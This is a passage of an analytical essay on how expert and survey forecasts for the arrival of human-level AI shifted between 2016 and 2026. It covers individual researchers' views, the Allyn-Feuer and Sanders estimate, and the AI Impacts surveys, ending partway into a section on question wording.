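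In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, argued in the *Noema* essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the best models of the day were already general AI. Their main reason was that the models could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in several languages and follow new instructions. They compared the models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could in principle run any program, and argued that later improvements would not change what kind of machine the models were.

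Agüera y Arcas and Norvig counted a system as general if it could attempt almost anything, while Hassabis was waiting for one that could also plan, remember and keep learning. They could therefore agree with him on the facts about GPT-4 and still disagree about whether general AI existed. Bengio was very impressed by the models, but he told the Senate that nobody had yet reached human-level AI.

### New evidence about the models

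In July 2023 the Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that, within six months, a handful of prominent researchers had shortened their estimates of when general AI would arrive from decades to potentially a few years. GPT-4 and the two public letters came out during those months, and ChatGPT came out just before. The shift could therefore reflect better models, a wave of opinion among people who know each other, or both.

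Researchers who changed their views before the letters are more informative. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that he revised his views "hard" during the pandemic, after seeing empirical evidence that a generative AI revolution was coming. People ridiculed him for taking GPT-3 seriously. He then took a job at OpenAI working on safety. By his account, he saw the evidence before he took the job and before the general mood changed, although a job can make it harder to change one's mind back.

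Bengio's own account also suggests that evidence changed his mind. He began by looking for reasons to dismiss ChatGPT, and changed his mind over weeks of seeing it do things he had not expected. He would not have needed to go through that process if he were only conforming to his colleagues.

Researchers drew different conclusions from GPT-4, however, depending on what they had expected beforehand and how long they thought the missing parts would take. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years had been how well transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, handled language. His forecast stayed roughly the same, because his plan already assumed that some method would succeed by about 2030. Bengio told the senators that he and LeCun thought parts of reasoning were still missing, while Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably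 already known. Bengio and LeCun still disagreed about how soon someone would supply the missing parts, which no test of GPT-4 could settle.

### Shared circles and company interests

Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had come to the same or very similar conclusions "without talking to each other", but their numbers may be less independent. Hinton posted his range of 5 to 20 years on 3 May, and Bengio's June post gives the same range and refers readers to one of Hinton's talks. Bengio may have decided independently that human-level AI was much closer, but settled on the same round figures because he had seen Hinton's. A count of expert opinions should therefore give these two forecasts somewhat less weight than two independent ones.

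Bengio says his concern grew through the winter and spring and led him to sign the pause letter in March. He warned that confirmation bias and self-serving bias probably affected his thinking, and that people become overcommitted to positions they have taken. Before 2023, those biases would have pulled him towards late dates for human-level AI. He had built his career on bringing it closer, and he found it painful to think that this might do great harm. That possibility was easier to ignore while human-level AI seemed a century away.

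Company interests matter more for Hassabis. In the month before his conference appearance, Google had merged its main AI research team with DeepMind and put him in charge, and Bove reports that he told the audience his priority was to build AI into more products. A forecast of general AI within a few years helps a company attract staff, money and attention, so listeners can reasonably suspect him of a business motive. He has raised the same suspicion about others. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, found him quick to criticise people who exaggerate the technology for business reasons, and at Stanford he suggested that raising money might be one of the "ulterior motives" behind some public messages.

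But a constant commercial interest cannot by itself explain a change of view. DeepMind already belonged to Google in 2016, when Suleyman said general AI was decades away. Competition became much fiercer after ChatGPT, so the commercial explanation is more plausible for Hassabis moving his forecast towards 2030 in early 2026 than for his 2023 statement, which largely repeated the founders' plan. He gives a technical reason for the later move, that AI agents had become useful in people's work that year. An outsider cannot tell how much each reason contributed.

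Legg's case also suggests that people's forecasts can influence where they work. He published his date before DeepMind existed, so working there cannot have led him to it. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to found or join companies that try to build it, so forecasts from those companies would be early even if nobody there shaded an answer to please an investor.

The claims that general AI had already arrived deserve the same scrutiny. Bubeck and his co-authors worked for Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and outside researchers could not repeat their tests on the same unreleased version of GPT-4. Agüera y Arcas worked for Google, but readers could judge the *Noema* essay for themselves because it relies on a definition and on abilities that anyone with internet access could test.

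Hofstadter's change of opinion is the hardest to explain by financial interest or the influence of the people around him. He had no AI product to promote, he had spent decades criticising the approach that produced the chatbots, and his new belief made him miserable.

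## Computer scientists who did not shorten their forecasts

ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not convince Yann LeCun that human-level AI was close. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, still expected it to take decades. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thought researchers understood intelligence too poorly to judge how far away human-level AI was. The roboticist Rodney Brooks kept to forecasts he had published in 2018.

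### What they forecast in 2023

In February 2023 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on Twitter that large language models, the type of program behind ChatGPT, were an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. In April he wrote that machines were still "missing something big", because babies and animals understand how the world works and AI systems do not. The New Statesman quoted that post in a profile of Hinton in June 2023, along with LeCun's remark that he had "no doubt that superhuman AI systems will eventually exist". That remark included no date, so it is consistent with either a short or a long forecast.

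LeCun also complained that Hinton had started thinking about the matter only a couple of months earlier, and had not previously believed that machines were anywhere near human level. Hinton did suggest in 2015, according to the New Statesman, that AI would not match the brain until at least 2070, which supports the second point. But his earlier view is a poor reason to dismiss his new forecast, because a person who gives up a late date he has held for years has usually seen something that surprised him.

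Ng said in a lecture at Stanford in 2023 that AI able to do anything a person can do was still decades away. Mitchell gave no date but explained her doubts in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which traced the field's repeated disappointments to mistaken assumptions about intelligence.

Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory and a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most give a year before which he thinks something will not happen. The list has no entry for general AI, but three entries come close:

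| Event | Not before |
|---|---|
| An AI system with a continuing existence, at the level of a mouse | 2030 |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 |
| A robot that understands its own existence, or people, as a six-year-old does | 2050 |

HLMI covers every task, including running a nursery school, which a machine could hardly do without a six-year-old's understanding of people. Brooks's list therefore implies that HLMI will not arrive before 2050 either. It implies much less about when a program that only does desk work will arrive.

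*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reprints the comments Brooks added to his predictions over the years. In January 2023 he wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs pushed "way past the old comparisons", such as the Turing test, though not consistently. A year later he named language models as the "next big thing" in AI that he had expected between 2023 and 2027. He had not guessed what it would be, and says he was lucky with the date. He was impressed but still saw no reason to expect the harder items sooner. He never edits the original predictions, so their dates could not have changed.

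### Missing abilities

LeCun's "something big" is a model of the physical world that a machine can use for planning. He described one design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The system observes the current situation, generates several sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and carries out the one whose predicted result comes closest to its goal. A language model produces its answer one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and LeCun doubts that training on text can teach it enough about the world to plan well.

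Hinton rejected the idea that a system must act on the world to understand it. "That's awfully tough on astrophysicists," he told the New Statesman, since they cannot act on black holes. But astrophysicists handled many ordinary objects as children before they learned about black holes, so the example shows only that understanding can extend beyond what a person has touched. Hinton accepted that handling objects changes one's understanding of them a lot, and he expected engineers to connect future models to robots, which LeCun called "easier said than done".

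Roger Grosse, a colleague of Hinton's at Toronto, told the magazine that the models' shortcomings were a matter of degree rather than kind, because each generation had improved very regularly as companies added data and computing power. If he is right, one can extend the trend to estimate when general AI will arrive, but there is no such trend for predicting when somebody will invent the new method that LeCun thinks is necessary. Most respondents to a 2025 survey by the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, also doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general AI.

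Brooks has a longer list of missing abilities. In 2018 he predicted that a conversational program able to keep track of long-term context would be in use by 2025, and in January 2026 he marked the prediction as too optimistic. He thinks such a program would need to remember past events and probably to update its model continuously. Hassabis names nearly the same gaps.

Brooks also doubts that language models are reliable. When he first used ChatGPT, he wanted to adapt a compiler to Apple's M1 chip. It gave him detailed instructions for calling library functions with plausible names, but he learned from his tools that the functions did not exist. He concludes that a language model produces something that sounds like an answer, and that developers will make models dependable more by building controls around them than by training them further.

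Brooks's most concrete objections are about what robots can physically do. A nine-year-old can climb out of a van, carry a light parcel up a staircase she has never seen, and work the handle of an unfamiliar drop box. Brooks wrote in 2026 that no robot had done anything like this, even in a laboratory demonstration, although he had hoped to see such a demonstration by then.

### Doubts about general intelligence

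In a 2021 paper, Mitchell questions whether progress on particular tasks is progress towards general intelligence. She borrows a comparison from Hubert Dreyfus, the critic who refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire: a monkey that climbs a tree has not taken a first step towards the moon. LeCun dislikes the term "general intelligence" because he regards human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities. He argued about this in public with Hassabis in December 2025, and Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

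In his Stanford lecture, Ng said that digital and biological intelligence developed along very different paths, so a model can far exceed people in some respects and fall far short in others. If general AI means a machine that can do everything a person can do, the date it arrives therefore depends on whatever machines are worst at.

These doubts are good reasons not to infer a date from rising test scores. They weaken forecasts of HLMI less, because a large enough set of specialised abilities would meet its definition even if nobody called the set intelligent.

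### The record of overconfidence

Brooks has worked in AI since 1976 and says the current excitement is the craziest he has seen. He thinks people confuse the pace of new research ideas with the much slower pace at which new technology spreads through the economy.

Self-driving cars are the sceptics' favourite example. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) collected 31 forecasts of their arrival, made between 1940 and 2023, and graded 27 as too optimistic and the other four as still open. The list is weaker evidence of over-optimism than it looks, because the forecasts were not a random sample and seven of the 27 failures came from Tesla's chief executive. But carmakers, a Nobel laureate and a quarter of the AI experts in a 1973 survey were also too optimistic.

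They explain that learning to drive is slow and expensive for a machine. The chess program AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, because a computer can make the moves and identify the winner at almost no cost. A car company has to send vehicles onto real roads for years, and dangerous situations are rare. Many jobs are more like driving than chess in this respect.

Events since then support a late date better than "never". Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, served five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, expected it to meet that target. The cars still need help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they blocked junctions because so many of them had stopped at dark traffic lights to request confirmation from remote staff.

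Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that sceptics also have a bad record. In a 1920 editorial, the *New York Times* argued that spaceflight was impossible because a rocket would have nothing to push against in a vacuum. The newspaper printed a correction in 1969, while astronauts were on their way to the moon.

### An estimate of less than 1% by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had done well in several forecasting competitions. They wrote their paper for an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of general AI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined general AI as AI that can "quickly and affordably be trained" to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already at work on a large scale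 by 2043, for less than $25 an hour, robots included, and called it "transformative AGI".

They split the event into ten steps and estimated the chance of each step, assuming the steps above it succeed. In the table below, each row of the third column shows the product of the 2043 estimates up to and including that row.

| Step | By 2043 | Product so far | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% | 85% |
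| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% | Not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 75% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% | 90% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.7% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 0.4% | 95% |
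| No derailment by depression | 95% | 0.4% | 98% |
| **All ten** | | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The lowest estimate, 16%, comes from a comparison with the brain. The researchers estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. They expected hardware to improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. A machine that needed as many operations as the brain would then still be about 1,000 times less cost-efficient, and better software would have to make up the difference. They were very uncertain how many operations general AI would need, giving an 80% chance that the number would be between a ten-thousandth of the brain's and ten thousand times the brain's.

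**How the product becomes so small.** The rule they use is correct:

P(all ten) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀,

where each p is the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. Ten steps at 60% each give 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. To reach even the judges' lowest figure of 10%, the steps would have to average about 79%, and to reach 45% they would have to average about 92%. So a forecaster can think every single step more likely than not and still end up below 1%.

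The usual objection is that people rarely estimate the p's as the rule requires, because they judge each step from today's standpoint instead of assuming that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one in which AI goes well and every step is 90% likely, and one in which it goes badly and every step is 30% likely. Judged from today, each step has a 60% chance. But the chance of all ten is ½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.3¹⁰, or about 17%, nearly thirty times the result of multiplying ten 60% chances together. Each success is evidence that the future is the good one, so the chance of the next step should rise to 75% after one success, 84% after two, and eventually close to 90%.

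Adding steps makes the error worse. If someone split "enough chips and electricity" into two steps and guessed 60% for each, the combined estimate for that row would fall from 46% to 36% and the final answer to about 0.3%, even though nothing in the world had changed.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw the objection coming and cite a famous case themselves. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by multiplying six stages at 50% each. A candidate who has survived five of those stages is no longer a coin toss at the sixth, and Trump won. They give three reasons why their own estimate is different:

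- They chose steps general enough to cover almost any route to general AI. Their one firm assumption about technology is that it will run on electrically powered semiconductor chips.
- They did adjust for earlier successes. Their 46% for chips and electricity is much higher than the figure they would give without assuming that AI was on course. They also raised the risks of war and regulation, since governments would react to machines that threatened jobs and military power.
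- The same method gives 41% by 2100, so it does not produce tiny numbers automatically.

The figure for 2100 shows that the method can give a high answer when the inputs are high, which nobody disputed, but not that the inputs for 2043 rise enough from one step to the next. The war estimate, for example, depends heavily on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, but a world that had already expanded chip production enormously would probably depend less on Taiwan. The table has five rows for events that could delay general AI and none for events that could speed it up, such as a race between governments.

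Removing all five of those rows raises the answer only from 0.4% to 1.1%. The result depends mainly on the first five rows, which probably share causes, because better algorithms could also speed up learning, cut running costs and improve the control of robots. Someone who kept the 60% for algorithms but thought each of the next four steps 80% likely once the earlier ones had happened would get 25%, or 9% with the delays included.

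Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI was unlikely to speed up the later steps before general AI had become cheap. Steam engines helped to mine the coal that powered them, and computers have long helped to design computer chips, yet neither set off a sudden jump in growth. They also argued that research is limited more by a lack of money than by a lack of clever people. Their case for a low probability is reasonable, given how demanding the contest's definition is, but 0.4% is more precise than ten rough guesses can support.

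### What the opponents disagree about

Much of the apparent conflict with Hinton and Bengio comes from that definition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list achievements that would not count, including building an AI as intelligent as a person that wrote bestsellers and well-cited scientific papers but cost too much to run widely. Hinton's view that AI will be smarter than people by 2043 and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast could therefore both be right.

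| Opponents | Main difference | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun and Hinton | Method | Hinton thinks existing networks already understand; LeCun wants a model of the world that can plan |
| LeCun and Bengio | Date | Both thought in 2023 that parts of reasoning were missing, but Bengio expected them much sooner |
| Ng and Hinton | Date | Ng kept to decades; Hinton moved to 5 to 20 years |
| Brooks and Hassabis | Date | Both want better memory and continuous learning; Hassabis expects general AI around 2030 |
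| Mitchell and the *Noema* essayists, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Definition | The essayists count breadth of ability as general intelligence; Mitchell does not |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders and the contest judges | Date | They used the same definition and the same deadline |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders and Hinton | Definition | Cheap, widely used AI with robots, against AI that is smarter than people |

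### Where they stood by 2026

LeCun's forecast later moved closer to those of his opponents. In late 2024 he wrote on X that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade. He said this did not contradict the "few thousand days" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested for superintelligence, but added that it could take much longer. He had named no year in his 2023 posts, so nobody can calculate how far his forecast moved. He remained just as critical of language models, and at the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that develops world models.

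Meta's interests are a poor explanation for Yann LeCun's scepticism. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also said in June 2023 that superintelligence was not close, but LeCun kept his view of language models after leaving the company. However, LeCun now has a company that would gain if the rest of the industry had chosen the wrong method.

Brooks had not brought any date forward. In January 2026 he judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well" but had been a little too optimistic overall. That summer he settled seven more of them early, including two about robots. He was confident that before 2028 no robot would be helping elderly people with several physical tasks, or carrying parcels from a van to inside the front door.

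Brooks's scoring favours pessimists. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2028" is correct if it happens in 2029, in 2090 or never. He is open about this, and says several of the predictions he scored as correct were wildly optimistic in hindsight. A good score shows that enthusiasts' dates were too early, but it cannot show that his own dates for dog-like or childlike robots are about right.

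He has also made new predictions for the decade to 2036. He expects robot hands in everyday use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and he expects researchers to try several replacements for today's artificial neurons without finding one that is clearly best.

The sceptics' case has weakened most in software. Programming takes planning, and a program that only looks right will fail when it is run. By 2026 language models could complete programming jobs that take a skilled person hours. Brooks acknowledges "real progress" in coding assistants, which no longer cause him the trouble ChatGPT did, but he considers coding a narrow field.

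Robots have not made comparable progress. In mid-2026 Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could navigate an ordinary cluttered home with steps. If desk work is enough to count as general AI, the models of 2026 are a strong reason to prefer Hinton's range to Ng's. But HLMI also requires machines that can do physical work such as wiring a house, and Brooks's objections still hold for that kind of work.

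## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

Hinton, LeCun and the other scientists who spoke out in 2023 were only a handful of people. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers more broadly four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. It combines their answers to estimate the date by which there is a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outdo human workers at every task. That date moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the 14 months to October 2023, and another five years earlier in the next 14 months.

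### How the 2023 survey worked

Katja Grace has led all four surveys. For the one in October 2023, she and her colleagues looked up everyone who had published in the previous year at six venues: the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part. They report a response rate of 15%.

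In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025 to defend the survey method, Grace describes how the team tried to reach a fair cross-section of the field. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views about the dangers of AI had no special reason to reply. The team announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents about $50 each. Before the launch, volunteers took the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant, and the team used their comments to improve the wording.

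The survey takes about 15 minutes, so nobody answered every question. Software assigned questions at random, and most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. There were 1,714 respondents on HLMI and 774 on FAOL, which is about occupations rather than tasks. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, so these numbers don't mean that most respondents skipped the hard questions, as some readers have assumed. The question skipped most often, about when the job of AI researcher would be automatable, still had a 90% answer rate among those who saw it.

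The questions about dates came in two forms. Half the respondents got fixed-probabilities questions, which asked how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got fixed-years questions, which usually asked for the chance of the event within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person got the same form throughout, to avoid confusion. Grace and colleagues gave the two forms equal weight in the combined forecast.

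### The dates from all four surveys

AI Impacts collected the answers to its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 figures below come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article about the results on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

| Survey | Respondents | Venues | Response rate | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
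|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | NeurIPS, ICML | Above 15% | – | 2061 | Before 2037 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | NeurIPS, ICML | – | 2029 | 2060 | – | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | All six | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | All six | 10% | – | 2042 | – | 2098 |

The HLMI date from the 2022 survey has been published as both 2059 and 2060. AI Impacts originally published 2059. By the next survey, the team had made small changes to its code and cleaned the data better, and the same answers then gave 2060. Portfolio still uses 2059. Because of the two figures, some accounts describe the fall to 2047 as 12 years and others as 13.

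The even-odds date for FAOL has moved much more erratically. It went from 2136 to 2164 between 2016 and 2022, while the date for HLMI hardly changed, and then fell by 48 years in the next survey. When the date is more than a century away, a small change in the probabilities people give for the next 50 years can move it by decades. The gap between the two dates was more than sixty years in each of the first three surveys and fell to 56 years in 2024.

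The fall between 2022 and 2023 is too large to be plausibly explained by chance in who received which question. Grace and colleagues tested this on answers to the fixed-probabilities questions, using Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the highest and lowest answers. If opinion had stayed the same, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 surveys for HLMI and once in 190 for FAOL. The test does not show whether the people who replied think like those who did not.

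The 2023 survey also contained a rough check on the HLMI date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Covering a fifth of the distance in five years, for example, would imply another 20 years at the same speed. The median of these projections was 19 years, close to the survey's 24-year forecast for HLMI and far below its 93-year forecast for FAOL. The projections ignore any acceleration, which makes them later, but each covers only one area, which makes them earlier than a forecast for every task, so the close match may be partly luck.

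Respondents' predictions for when HLMI would arrive varied widely, as they had in 2022, but they did not seem to realise how much they disagreed. Only 10% thought that they differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher on this question, and 44% said "not much".

### Why the date for HLMI moved more than the dates for single tasks

The surveys also cover narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it in less than a year if it chose to. In 2023, each respondent made forecasts for four of the 39 tasks, which produced about 250 estimates per task.

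The 2022 survey included 32 of the same tasks. Their even-odds dates moved earlier by only 1.0 year on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Grace and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.0 years and a standard error of 0.18. With 32 tasks, that standard deviation would normally give a standard error of about 0.35, but the average shift is clearly different from zero with either figure.

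It looks odd that researchers brought general AI 13 years closer and its parts only one year closer. Much of the contrast disappears, however, if one compares how far away each event seemed in each survey:

| Event | Years away in 2022 | Years away in 2023 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 7 | 4 | 43% |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 37 | 24 | 35% |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 142 | 93 | 35% |

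The two even-odds dates moved by 13 and 48 years, but the time remaining until each fell by roughly a third. A researcher who came to believe that AI was developing one and a half times as fast as expected would cut every waiting time by a third. The 43% is less reliable because rounding to whole years matters a lot with such small numbers.

The same cut would hardly change the dates of tasks that were already close. If an event was *r* years away in the first survey and *t* years passed before the second, cutting the remaining time by a third moves its date earlier by

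*r*/3 − *t*.

Here *t* is about 1.2 years. For a task that was six and a half years away, the formula moves the date one year earlier, the same as the average for the 32 tasks. For a task less than about three and a half years away, the result is negative, so the date moves later even though the forecaster has become more optimistic. This may be why some of the 11 tasks moved later. AI Impacts also kept every task from 2016 on the list, including any that machines could already do, and a respondent who thinks a task is already feasible can't give a date earlier than the day of the survey.

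Of 18 tasks, 15 had later predicted dates in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey, although the date for HLMI was 14 years earlier. The expected wait for HLMI had fallen by 47%, from 45 years to 24. If the wait for each task had fallen by the same percentage, any task less than about 15 years away in 2016 would still have had a later date in 2023, because seven years had passed. Researchers could therefore have become much more optimistic about AI as a whole and still have postponed most of the tasks they expected soonest.

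A proportional cut is a simple explanation of the average answers for tasks and for HLMI, but another explanation also fits them. ChatGPT was a single program that could write, translate, answer questions and produce code, none of which was new by itself. It could have persuaded researchers that one system would eventually cover every task, even if it didn't lead them to expect any particular task much sooner. In that case, they changed their minds about the step from many separate skills to a complete set.

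Publicity may also have influenced the respondents, though their other answers don't suggest general alarm. The survey took place at the end of a year of headlines and two open letters warning about danger. Mood could affect answers about general AI more than answers about specific tasks, because a researcher who works with robots has good grounds for estimating when one will fold laundry, but far less evidence about when machines will do everything. But general alarm should also have raised at least some of the respondents' other estimates. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome of HLMI, such as human extinction, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and their median answers on whether progress would become explosive after HLMI were the same in both years.

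The respondents' reports on their own areas are harder to reconcile with a sudden belief in faster progress. Grace and colleagues asked whether a person's area had advanced more in the first or the second half of the time they had worked in it. The share who chose the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The four-point rise from 2022 to 2023 is small compared with the one-third cut in the waiting time for HLMI. But the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so the second half was two and a half years long, and ChatGPT had been out for only the last eleven months of it.

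The average researcher's estimate also changed much less than those of the best-known converts. Judging by the midpoints of his ranges, Bengio cut his estimate from about 45 years to about 10, a drop of more than three quarters.

### Who answered in 2023

The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered only researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The 2023 survey added four venues. If researchers from those venues had expected HLMI sooner than the others, the forecast date would have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind. Grace and colleagues compared the two groups and found similar opinions.

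Where respondents had studied made more difference. In 2023, those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. In both previous surveys, Asian-educated respondents had also expected it sooner than those educated in North America. In the extreme case that the new venues had raised the share of Asian-educated respondents from 30% to 50%, the combined date would have moved by roughly 20% of 11 years, or just over two years, leaving most of the 13-year change unexplained.

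The team looked up what it could about a large number of non-respondents. Most groups had responded at similar rates, with two main exceptions. Women were about 66% as likely to respond as the average researcher, but they were only around a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely to respond. If they made up half of those invited, they would be about 42% of respondents, and correcting the imbalance would bring the HLMI date forward by about a year. AI Impacts points out that critics usually suspect the opposite bias, toward earlier dates.

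People quitting partway could also have distorted the results, but 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the final page. Around 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, and they could have seen at most its first three pages.

Even a representative sample of AI researchers would not be a sample of good forecasters. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research in which specialists forecast poorly in their own subjects. Respondents may also see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of other people's. When asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, respondents gave 91 answers in the computer and mathematical category, more than in any other, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners.

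### The low response rate

After AI Impacts posted the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, critics argued that the answers were probably biased because the response rate was 15%. They also doubted that everyone in such a broad group could be an expert. A defender of the survey replied that it was meant for people who publish in machine learning, and that nobody had claimed these researchers were experts on risk.

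A 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A later survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers had a 4% response rate. These comparisons suggest that the team didn't run the survey badly, but they do little to address the critics' main worry, since a survey with a normal response rate can still miss people whose views differ from those of the respondents.

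How much that matters depends on who is missing. Some rough arithmetic shows the possibilities, starting from the survey's average of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047:

| Possible problem | Assumption | Corrected chance by 2047 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers rushed to take part | They are 10.3% of respondents, gave 80% on average, and should not count at all | About 47% |
| Sceptics refused on principle | They are 10% of non-respondents and would all have said 0% | About 46% |
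| Non-respondents in general are a little more doubtful | They would have said 38% on average | About 40% |

The answers in the middle column are invented, but the sizes of the first two groups are based on real responses. In the survey, 10.3% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of safety researchers. The 10% for sceptics comes from what Grace calls a tiny informal poll. Even with extreme answers, each of these groups changes the result by only three or four points. A mild difference between people who replied and people who didn't changes it far more, because 85% of those invited did not reply.

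AI Impacts' checks are good at ruling out the first problem but much weaker against the third. They compare the sex, education and other visible characteristics of the two groups, and people who match on all of these can still disagree about AI. Grace's best evidence on opinion comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines, and so are unlikely to have taken part out of concern. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is reassuring about the survey's results on risk, but the group's dates might still differ from the whole sample's. A more direct test would be to press a few hundred non-respondents to answer the HLMI question alone, as Müller and Bostrom tried to do with 28.

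The change between surveys is more reliable than the dates themselves. If respondents are always somewhat more enthusiastic than non-respondents, every survey produces a date that is too early, but the difference between two surveys is still about right. The mix of respondents would have had to change sharply between the summer of 2022 and October 2023 to produce a false 13-year shift. ChatGPT might have caused such a change by making enthusiasts keener to give their views, but the two surveys had the same organisers, nearly the same questions and similarly vague invitations, and respondents from the newly added venues gave similar answers to those from the old ones.

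### The 2024 survey and the missing company researchers

AI Impacts sent invitations for the fourth survey to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, 2,052 replied. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts describes the survey on its website as the largest of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey had over a thousand more respondents.

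The mistaken invitations make the response rate slightly uncertain. Nearly a quarter of those who replied did not belong in the sample. If the same share of those who did not reply also did not belong, about 15,300 of the addresses were valid and the rate was still 10%. If almost all the other addresses were valid, the rate was closer to 8%. Either rate is well below the 15% of 2023, so the people who replied could have differed more from the rest.

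The move from 2047 to 2042 needs more caution than the one before it because it is smaller and came with a lower response rate. In the same survey, the median answer to a general question about the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 5% to 10%. Researchers may have become more worried and begun to expect HLMI sooner, or more of the worried ones may have replied. The FAOL forecast gives some support to the first explanation because it moved in the same direction and by a similar proportion. The remaining time fell by 25% for HLMI, from 24 years to 18, and by 20% for FAOL, from 93 years to 74. But a change in who replied could also have moved both forecasts.

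The survey's organisers think it probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, because they find participants through publications and those companies have published less and less at the six venues. A researcher who spent 2023 training an unreleased model and wrote no papers would not have received an invitation, however much they knew about the technology.

People at these companies have tended to give early dates, as Legg and Hassabis did, so leaving them out probably makes the combined date somewhat too late. The effect may be small. If they should have been 10% of the sample but were entirely missing, and would have given an 80% chance of HLMI by 2042, including them would raise the average probability for that year from 50% to 53%. The comparison with earlier surveys may also be affected, because if the companies' share of the sample has been shrinking, the views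 of researchers as a whole could have shifted by more than the five years recorded.

Surveying more company staff would bring in people who have seen the newest systems, but also people whose employers gain from the belief that general AI is close. The organisers cannot fix both problems by choosing different venues, but they could publish the answers of company and university researchers separately so that readers can see how much the two groups differ.

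## How question wording and averaging change the survey's date

AI Impacts' best-known result, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, is one of the dates that its October 2023 survey can produce. Changing the question's wording moves the date by decades. The averaging method matters less at the 50% point but greatly changes the earlier and later parts of the forecast.

| Answers used | Even-odds date |
|---|---|
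| HLMI, respondents asked for a year | 2040 |
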